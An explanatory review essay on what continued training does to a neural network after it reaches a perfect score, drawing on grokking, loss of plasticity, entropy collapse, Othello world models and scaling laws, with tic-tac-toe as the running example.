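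The comparison should use the networks' own moves, without search, because search can make up for a weaker network. Jones found that a network trained with ten times more compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. The share of correct moves is a better measure than the loss. In 2022 experiments, Neumann and Gros found that the loss on positions labelled by a solver was a poor guide to how playing strength grew with network size.

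Changing only a network's size is difficult in self-play, because a larger network plays different games and so trains on different data. Any improvement might come from the new positions rather than from its size. Training every network on the same set of positions avoids this. The best learning rate for a small network may also be wrong for a large one, so the fairest approach is to try the same number of training settings for each size and compare the best results.

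If the larger network does no better, the result is harder to interpret. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a larger network that matched the smaller one it grew out of but didn't overtake it in the training time available, though it might have done so later. Song and Ye found that their larger networks memorised the training problems first and solved new ones only after a delay, whereas smaller networks learned to do both at about the same time. If an experimenter compares two such networks as soon as their training scores reach the maximum, the smaller one can look better even though the larger one would eventually match it.

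The answer key for tic-tac-toe removes some of this doubt. If the small network already plays every position correctly, a larger one cannot play better. If networks of every size stop at the same accuracy below 100 per cent, even after long training and careful tuning, the training positions or the training method are more likely to be limiting them than their size.

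## What can still improve after a perfect training score

A large enough network can get every training example right by memorising the answers. If it keeps training on the same examples, it sometimes starts to answer new ones correctly too. In the LessWrong thread, abramdemski raised this effect, which is called grokking. It shows that a network can reach a perfect training score long before it has finished learning. A language model trained on a single maths problem also kept improving after it had learned that problem, but apparently for a different reason.

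### The late jump in modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered grokking when they trained small transformers on part of a small arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. One table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so at the start it had no information that 49 comes after 48.

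The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 weight updates. On the other half it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 updates, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of those entries right. Its loss on this held-out half rose between roughly 100 and 100,000 updates. An experimenter who stopped after 10,000 updates would have seen a perfect training score and a rising held-out loss, and would probably have concluded that more training could only do harm.

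The network was large enough to memorise its half of the table, which contains about 31,000 bits of answers. It had about 400,000 parameters, several times more than it needed at any of the measured storage rates.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. When Power and colleagues trained it on larger shares, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. With smaller shares, the network still reached 100 per cent on the held-out entries, but much later. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time by 40 to 50 per cent when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries.

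The network did not generalise on every table. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it still had not generalised after 100,000 updates, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the entries. Although the formula is short, the network only memorised its results, as it would have memorised random numbers.

### Two solutions that fit the same examples

To find out what changes during the delay, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It had been trained with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

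The trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles. If the number $a$ becomes a rotation by $a/113$ of a full turn, then adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and going past a full turn does the wrapping around automatically. For example, 100 and 20 give 120/113 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 7/113, so the answer is 7. The network does this at several speeds at once. For each possible answer $c$, it computes approximately

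$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the right answer all five cosines equal 1. With a single slow rotation the neighbouring answers would score almost as well, but with these five speeds the sum is 5 at the right answer and about −2 at the next number along, if all five count equally.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but removing everything else improved the loss by 70 per cent.

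They then measured how much the network had relied on these frequencies at earlier stages of training. Each epoch was a single update based on all the training pairs. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the pairs and hardly used the frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the training loss and the held-out loss both stayed flat, but the network was steadily building the rotation method and relying on it more for the training pairs. The held-out loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers faded.

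Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training switches from one solution to the other. The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay. After every training answer is right, larger weights still lower the prediction loss, but they also raise the penalty in the second term.

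Suppose a memorising solution gives every training answer a probability of 99.9 per cent and its squared weights sum to 1,000, while a general solution gives the same probabilities with a sum of 250. The prediction loss is 0.001 for both. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001, the penalty is 0.05 for the first and 0.0125 for the second. The total loss can therefore still fall from 0.051 to 0.0135, even though the network already makes no mistakes on its training data.

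The network memorises first because memorising is faster to learn than the general solution. The general solution develops slowly, but training strengthens it because it needs smaller weights to produce confident answers. The memorised solution then contributes less to the fit, and weight decay shrinks its weights. The memorised solution gives wrong answers on held-out examples, so accuracy on them jumps only when the general solution outweighs it.

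The general solution needs smaller weights than memorising only if there are enough examples. Memorising each new example requires larger weights, whereas a rule that already covers the example can stay as it is. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the weights of networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, and of networks that used almost nothing but the rotation method. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general solution, and the researchers used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported before.

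The first prediction is ungrokking. Researchers took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the full table fell to nearly zero, and changing the strength of the weight decay did not change that size. The second prediction is semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two solutions are about equally efficient. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended this way, one of them at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how networks work internally, cites both predictions as support for this explanation.

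### How much depends on weight decay

Weight decay also had a large effect on grokking in later experiments. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of weight decay, on modular arithmetic with 97 numbers.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average time to generalise (1.0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 6.0 |
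| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 21 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The delay grows as weight decay gets weaker, so the runs at 0.01 and 0.001 may have ended too soon. Strong decay seems to shrink the weights too much for the network to learn the rule reliably. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also varied the depth and type of network, and found that weight decay mattered most for whether and when grokking occurred.

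*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) gives an exact account of the delay for simple linear models. Some changes to the weights alter predictions for new examples without altering any training prediction. The training data can't correct the weights in those directions, so only weight decay acts on them, and it is slow. If each update shrinks such a weight by 0.1 per cent, the weight takes about 6,900 updates to fall to a thousandth of its starting size. At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 69,000. Weight decay therefore directs the drift among equally good settings towards smaller weights. The measured delay in modular addition also followed the predicted pattern.

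But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues' run on division, the best-known example of grokking, did not use it, though Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete for this reason. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours the general solution, though more weakly. One possible mechanism is gradient descent's slow movement towards the largest margin, which Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay occurs without weight decay. In that model, regularisation affects how long the delay lasts and whether the network can reach a given held-out accuracy.

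Grokking doesn't require a small sum of squared weights either. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced the usual penalty on squared weights with other penalties, such as one on their absolute values. The networks still grokked, and with the absolute-value penalty the sum of squares increased while they generalised. Grokking seems to depend on something in training favouring the general solution over the memorised one.

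Grokking also depends on the size of a network's starting weights. A network that starts with very large weights fits the training data quickly, but its weights take much longer to shrink to a size at which it generalises. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) varied the starting size to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

Varma and colleagues expect the same competition between solutions in large language models, but without a sudden jump. They argue for this but don't test it experimentally. Arithmetic modulo 113 has one inefficient solution that a network learns quickly and one efficient solution that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and a model probably learns solutions to these at many different speeds. If they are right, late improvement in a large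 model would be gradual and hard to distinguish from ordinary learning.

### A language model trained on one problem

In grokking, the network is trained on the correct answers. The closest test in reinforcement learning is the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got better at other problems while it continued training on a problem it had already learned.

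The problem is about the pressure of wind on a sail. The solver has to find a constant and then take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key lists 12.8, which is slightly wrong, but using 12.7 instead made little difference to the results. The model received a reward for each answer that matched the key.

Before training, the model averaged 17.6 per cent on six maths benchmarks. Training on the sail problem raised the average to 35.0 per cent, training on a geometry problem raised it to 35.7, and training on 1,209 different problems raised it to 35.9.

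Accuracy on each training problem was close to 100 per cent before step 100. The average benchmark score then rose by 3.4 between steps 100 and 1,540 for the model trained on the sail problem, and by 9.9 between steps 500 and 2,000 for the one trained on the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues write these gains with a percentage sign, but they almost certainly mean percentage points, because they also describe a rise from 36.0 to 63.4 as 27.4 per cent. The two gains may slightly overstate the improvement, because steps 1,540 and 2,000 are where the models had their best averages. Two of the benchmarks contain only 30 questions each.

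To find the cause, the team trained the model on the sail problem with different parts of the objective switched on. The results below are the highest percentages of correct answers each run reached on each benchmark. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Parts of the objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| Reward | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
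| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The reward produced most of the gain, and weight decay added nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain was not grokking. But their weight decay was so weak that, at the settings they report, it would have shrunk the weights by less than 0.02 per cent over the whole run, so removing it could hardly have changed anything. The experiment shows that the gain did not need weight decay, but it does not show what stronger decay would have done.

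The table covers the whole run, and most of the improvement came early. Later improvement depended much more on the entropy bonus, without which the benchmark results hardly improved after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling the training answers more randomly added another 0.8.

The bonus encouraged varied answers, which also caused occasional mistakes on the training problem. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient from the reward was still above zero after step 100. So although the model looked saturated on a graph, it was not strictly saturated, and its training never reached the equilibrium that the claim describes.

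### Did the model already have the skill?

A common objection to the experiment is that one problem about a sail can't teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory. On this view, the model must have learned these from the large amount of text it trained on earlier, and the reward only made it use them. Wang and colleagues largely agree, concluding that the reasoning ability was already "buried in the base model".

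Much of the paper's own evidence supports this. The untrained model could already do every step of the sail problem except the cube root, and it answered 12.7 more than half the time. On other problems, it often lost marks because the marking program looks for the final answer inside a box, and only about 60 per cent of the model's MATH500 answers had one. When the team rewarded the model just for giving an answer the program could read, whether right or wrong, its average score rose from 17.6 to 29.2 per cent, which is two-thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

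A model can improve even without changes to its weights. Putting the sail problem and a worked solution into the prompt of a larger, 7-billion-parameter model raised its average from 22.4 to 37.4 per cent, while training it on the problem raised the average to 40.2. Training the smaller model with only the entropy bonus, and no reward, raised its MATH500 result from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent in 20 steps, but longer training this way turned its output into nonsense.

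The starting model also made a great difference. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose only from 17.5 to 19.0 per cent after training on the sail problem. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied seven models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning worked poorly on most of them, and their results on the AIME competition stayed near zero. The team then trained the models on about 27 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of selected text, much of it maths, code and science, before applying reinforcement learning. After both stages, the models averaged between 29 and 42 over six reasoning benchmarks, up from under 12 for the original models. Training on the extra text changed more than 90 per cent of the weights, whereas reinforcement learning changed about 5 per cent.

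Wang and colleagues also cite Yue and colleagues, who let models try each problem many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the original models could already find the answers and that training mainly helped them do so in fewer attempts.

Some evidence points the other way, because the late gains in the sail experiment didn't come from how the answers were presented. At step 60, 97 per cent of the model's MATH500 answers were boxed, and 69.8 per cent were correct. By step 1,860, slightly fewer were boxed but 74.0 per cent were correct. When another language model judged the answers without regard to the box, the share marked correct rose similarly, from 70.6 to 74.6 per cent.

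Runwal and colleagues report that during reinforcement learning, one of their models gradually began to solve problems it could not solve at first. This is harder to explain as better use of an existing skill, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many failed attempts it took to count a problem as unsolvable. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 98 per cent chance of failing 16 times in a row.

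The evidence from the experiment with one problem favours the objection. The model did become more capable, since it improved on problems it had not trained on, but most of what it used was probably already in its weights. A small network that starts from random weights and only plays tic-tac-toe has no earlier training to draw on, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same late improvement from it.

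### When every position has been in training

Grokking doesn't need any earlier training, so it could happen in such a network. But it only completes the rule behind the training task. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 epochs. It had learned the rule after about 14,000 and stayed stable from then on. By that point it could add nearly any pair of its 113 numbers. More training couldn't extend the rule to a 114th number, because the network has no input for one. Once held-out accuracy is also perfect, grokking can't improve the network any further.

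In tic-tac-toe, training can include all 4,520 unfinished positions. If the network plays every one correctly, no held-out positions remain, and a switch from memorised answers to a general rule wouldn't change any of its moves. The switch might still happen inside the network, and the sum of its squared weights might fall, but it might also never happen. Varma and colleagues point out that when there are few possible inputs, even the complete set may be below the critical size, above which the general solution needs smaller weights than memorisation. For addition modulo 113, some networks generalised from as few as 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, so the complete table is well above the critical size. Tic-tac-toe has fewer positions and a less regular rule, and its critical size could be higher than 4,520.

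To look for grokking, an experimenter could hold out a fifth of the 765 families of positions and train the network on the rest, using an answer key and weight decay. Training would run a hundred times longer than the network needs to get the training positions right. If accuracy on the held-out families rises late, the network still had something to learn from its data when its training score reached the maximum. If it rises together with training accuracy, as Nanda and colleagues found when they trained on enough pairs, there is no delayed improvement to gain from longer training. If it never rises, the network may be unable to compute the rule, or memorising may require smaller weights than computing it.

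Self-play makes the same process less reliable. Training against an answer key steadily counteracts weight decay, but in self-play a nearly perfect player gets that correction only from occasional mistakes. The network might still move towards the solution with smaller weights, but its play could also get worse for a while.

If the network has trained on every position and switches to a general rule, the gain can only show up outside the original game. For example, a network that recognises double threats by a rule might need less training on a four-by-four board than one that has memorised 4,520 answers.

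## What can be lost when training continues

More training can also make a network worse. At the maximum score, the rewards hardly push the weights in any direction, but noise, the optimiser and weight decay still change them. Some of these changes damage the network, though the score may not drop until much later.

### An ant that stops walking

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used PPO to train networks to control a simulated ant with eight joints. The reward at each step depends on how far forward the ant moves and how much force it uses. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the ant jumps too high. The researchers left the task unchanged for 50 million steps.

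On average over 30 runs, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode and could no longer learn to walk efficiently.

PPO doesn't always collapse like this. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Dohare's group demonstrated the effect in 2023, and reproduces it on several simulated robots. Performance on those robots fell gradually as training went on, but on others it did not collapse.

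This can happen even on a fixed task, because the training data keeps changing. PPO plays a batch of episodes with the current policy, uses them for several updates and then plays a new batch. As *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) explains, each change to the policy changes both the situations that come up and the values the network has to predict.

Adam, the usual optimiser, can react badly to such changes. It changes each weight by

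$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, $m$ covers roughly the last 10 updates and $v$ roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the gradients have been close to zero for a long time, as they are near the maximum score, and then ten gradients of ordinary size $g$ arrive in a row. By the tenth, $m$ has reached 65 per cent of $g$ but $\sqrt{v}$ only 10 per cent, so the weight changes by about $6.5\alpha$. A steady stream of equal gradients would change it by only $\alpha$ per update.

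If both averages cover the same period, the change can never exceed $\alpha$, but this simple remedy doesn't always work. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a PPO program that reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps and became unstable after 600,000. When both averages covered the same period, it learned faster, reaching 700 in under 100,000 steps, but it also collapsed very quickly. On a version of the ant task with changing friction, a specially tuned Adam made the failure less severe but didn't prevent it.

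PPO has its own safeguard, called clipping, which stops the objective from rewarding further change in a move's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction since the batch was collected. But the network uses the same weights for every situation, so updates for other moves and situations can still change that probability. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that clipping stops working when the network's internal representations deteriorate. Performance then collapses and can't recover, because the network has also lost capacity to learn. Regularising the representations reduced the problem.

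Other remedies act directly on the weights. *Weight Clipping* kept every weight within fixed limits, and performance continued to improve on the robots where PPO had collapsed. Dohare and colleagues penalised large weights in the ant's network, which helped but kept the weights too small for the ant to settle on good behaviour. They got the best results by combining a slight penalty with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used units. The ant then kept improving for all 50 million steps.

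The ant's policy was good when it began to collapse, but nobody knows the maximum score for this task, and the policy was probably still far from it. The experiment therefore shows that continued training can destroy a good policy, but not that it will destroy a perfect one. In tic-tac-toe, a player at equilibrium keeps producing much the same training games, so changes in the training data should cause less trouble. An experimenter can also save a copy of the weights when the score peaks, so that a later collapse wastes compute but loses no ability.

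### Networks that learn new tasks badly

A network can keep its score and still lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Tests on the original game don't reveal the loss, because the network has nothing new to learn there.

Dohare and colleagues measured plasticity with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 images for each task, and the researchers then tested it on 200 others. It got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

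Earlier training can help a network for a while before it starts to hurt its accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers taught a network to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to lose plasticity, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

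Part of the reason is that units stop working. A common activation function replaces negative sums with zero. If a unit's sum is negative for every example, its output is always zero, and so is the gradient for the weights leading into it, so those weights can't recover. In a series of 800 tasks using images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently each time, up to a quarter of the units stopped working. With the Adam optimiser, the share levelled off at around 60 per cent.

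Two other changes accompanied the loss of plasticity. The weights grew, which tends to slow learning, and more of the units duplicated one another. These correlations don't fully explain the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made it worse, although all three measures looked much the same as without dropout.

Continual backpropagation replaces units that contribute little to the output. It gives each new unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that at first it doesn't affect what the network has already learned. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found growing numbers of inactive units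 across various algorithms and environments, and proposed a similar method of recycling them.

Reinforcement learning across several games gives similar results. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that networks lost the ability to learn good policies when they cycled through a series of Atari games. Keen Technologies gives the example of Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many games at once, which was worse at learning a new game after learning the others.

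A network that only ever plays tic-tac-toe doesn't face a series of new tasks, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity may not decline over a small number of tasks. But most of the ant network's units went dormant, and its weights grew, even on a single unchanged task. A small network may be more vulnerable, since in the experiment with digits, networks with 100 units per layer lost more plasticity than those with 10,000. Training on an answer key also keeps the weights growing after the network has stopped making mistakes, unless weight decay limits their growth.

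More recent remedies change how the program collects its training games. Mayor and colleagues (2025), cited in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), found that larger batches of independently collected experience often help PPO to keep learning. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which PPO gets stuck below the best result. They trace some of these plateaus to sampling, because the loss estimated from a batch eventually becomes a poor guide to the true objective, even when the network has enough capacity and has explored enough. Playing up to a million copies of a game at once gives better estimates, since the random error in an average over a million independent games is about 32 times smaller than in an average over a thousand.

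A network that has stopped improving may therefore need only more games per update. More games can't raise a score already at its maximum, but they would average out much of the noise that makes a perfect player's weights drift.

### Moves that drop out of practice

As a network learns, it usually concentrates its probability on fewer moves, so the entropy of its policy falls. In the two-move game, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 when both moves are equally likely, 0.33 when the right one has a probability of 90 per cent and 0.06 at 99 per cent. Because only one move is right, successful learning produces this fall in entropy. The fall becomes a problem when the network stops trying moves it could still learn from.

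Researchers have measured this in language models, where a "move" is the next word or piece of a word. As *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes, Cui and colleagues trained 11 publicly available models with three reinforcement learning methods and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. They found that this formula fitted the results well:

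$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $R$ is performance on held-out problems, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and when entropy reaches zero it can rise no further than $b - a$. For example, if $a = 100$ and $b = 150$, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.3 has a performance of 15 per cent. A 73 per cent fall in entropy brings performance to 41.6, and the remaining fall to zero adds only 8.4 points, for a maximum of 50.

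Entropy falls because training mostly makes likely moves likelier. When a move that already has a high probability turns out better than expected, the update concentrates the policy further. Reinforcing a good move with a low probability evens out the probabilities and raises entropy, but the network rarely plays such moves.

The formula describes ordinary training, and its maximum isn't a fixed limit on the model. Cui's team developed two methods, one of them called KL-Cov, that hold back the updates most responsible for the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods, reports that after entropy levelled off under ordinary training with GRPO, it was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 40.6 on seven maths benchmarks with KL-Cov and 38.6 with GRPO. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 52.2 with KL-Cov and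 45.8 with GRPO.

Lowering entropy can also help, however. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes models that got better at reasoning when researchers rewarded them only for low entropy, not for correct answers. But low entropy may make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in models whose entropy fell further.

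In tic-tac-toe, a network that narrows its play can lose what it has learned without its score falling. A perfect player can always open in the centre without scoring worse, but in self-play it then stops seeing the positions that follow other openings. The reward no longer corrects its play in those positions, while updates for other positions still change the weights it uses there. These side effects can be large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied networks that estimate the value of each move and play the one with the highest estimate. In a typical setup with DQN on Atari games, the preferred move changed in a large share of situations within a handful of updates.

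A perfect tic-tac-toe player could therefore start making mistakes in positions it used to play correctly, with no change in its self-play score. Starting some training games from each legal position would keep the network practising those positions.

### Does a perfect player need a model of its game?

Training to perfection might even remove the network's knowledge of how the game works. In an online discussion of Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, one participant suggested first training a network on legal moves to give it a good model of the game, then freezing those weights and adding new layers to learn to play well. Another expected this to fail if training continued for long enough, because facts that don't affect winning wouldn't help a network trained only to win, and its final policy would not use them.

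As an extreme example, the commenter imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first turn. A perfect player only has to press the button and doesn't need to learn anything about Othello.

The commenter's real-world example was chess endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Programs that use them play those endings perfectly, but the tables contain no concepts such as an exposed king or a strong pawn. The commenter argued that once the programmers had the answers, they no longer needed whatever model of chess they had used to compute them.

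Another participant asked for evidence that reinforcement learning converges this far. Developers stop training large language models long before convergence, because continuing would be a poor use of compute. Many settings of the weights can also produce the same perfect play, some using a model of the game and others using rules of thumb. On this view, what a network keeps depends on which of these solutions training tends to find.

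The first commenter accepted part of this. Most networks would not converge fully outside simple problems like Othello, and a very large model controlling a robot would have enough capacity to keep knowledge it did not need. But a small network trained to copy the robot's behaviour might never acquire that knowledge, or might lose it.

For a small network with a simple game, neither reply is much help, because such a network can get close to convergence and has little spare capacity. But the argument still has a gap. Perfect play may not require a model of the game, but that doesn't mean training will remove one. At the maximum score, the reward doesn't push against an unused model any more than it supports it. Something else would have to erase it, such as weight decay, noise or a new task that needed the same units. The endgame tables don't fill this gap, because nobody trained them. They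 show only that perfect play is possible without concepts. (A table of results isn't quite self-sufficient either, because the program still needs the rules to find out which positions it can move to.)

### Boards inside Othello networks

In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move turns over lines of the opponent's discs, which can reach the far side of the board. Othello-GPT received only the moves so far, from games of random legal moves. To predict which moves were legal next, it had to work out what was on the board.

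*Emergent World Representations* found that the network represented the board internally. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes got about 20 per cent of squares wrong, but probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2 per cent wrong. Probes can mislead because a powerful one may work out the board itself, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to represent a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

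Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a simpler representation. The earlier linear probes classified discs as black or white, but the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on this distinction work well, and adding or subtracting the corresponding direction in the network's activity changes its moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu found that even their smallest networks, with one layer and one attention head, played fairly well and contained a linear representation of the board.

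One result from the Othello work is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. A second version of Othello-GPT, trained on games between good players, seemed to have a much less accurate internal board, which would make sense if good play needs less of the board than legal play does. But that network was trained to imitate recorded games rather than to win, and it had far fewer games to learn from. It may never have formed an accurate board that further training could discard.

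These results also don't apply directly to tic-tac-toe. A network that receives the nine squares as input doesn't have to reconstruct the board, so finding the board inside it would be little evidence that it understood the game. Stronger evidence would be a representation of something it wasn't given, such as which squares would create a double threat.

### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have a model of their environment. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The Othello probes found a representation of the current board, which is less than a world model in this sense.

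The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals on request, including goals with several steps. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability of success. If it manages this for all goals of up to $n$ steps, anyone who can observe its choices can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

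If an event has a probability of 50 per cent and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals of 10 steps and 7.5 points for goals of 100 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stuck door with some unknown probability. An experimenter offers the robot two goals for the next 100 pushes: open the door at most 30 times, or open it more than 30 times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The experimenter can repeat the offer with other numbers to find where the robot's choice switches, which gives the approximate probability that a push succeeds.

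Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

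The theorem doesn't apply to a tic-tac-toe network, mainly because the network has only one goal. It has no input for any other goal, so an experimenter can't offer it the choices that the proof requires. Richens and colleagues say that fully determining how an environment works requires the best policy for several goals.

The theorem's other conditions also cause difficulties. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, but in tic-tac-toe marks never leave the board. Automatically starting a new game could fix this. The environment must also stay the same, but in self-play the opponent changes. The uncertain part of tic-tac-toe is the opponent's reply. A policy that secures a draw against everyone can be the same whatever the opponent's habits, so its moves needn't reveal those habits.

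The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the argument about discarded models. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent only has goals it must achieve with its next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. This result doesn't quite cover tic-tac-toe, where winning takes several moves, but it shows that perfect performance on a narrow enough set of goals doesn't require a world model.

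A network with one goal may still have a model, because the theorem uses only the agent's choices, and a network may contain information that never affects them. To look for such information, an experimenter could save one copy of a tic-tac-toe network when its score reaches the maximum and another after a hundred times as much training, then test how well probes can find double threats in each. If probes do worse on the later copy only when training included weight decay, weight decay probably erased the information. If they also do worse without weight decay, noise is a more likely cause.

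## What more compute gets out of a fixed dataset

An experimenter with more computing power but the same data can train the network for longer, train a larger one, train several, or use a different training method. If a network has levelled off because it has learned everything in its data, none of these should help.

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on language models, because developers are running short of text. The compute used to train these models grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

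### The floor in the scaling law

A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, because $e^3 \approx 20$. Unless stated otherwise, the losses below are measured on held-out text.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One formula described the results well:

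$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the loss from limited network size, and the third is the loss from training on limited text, with each token seen only once. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

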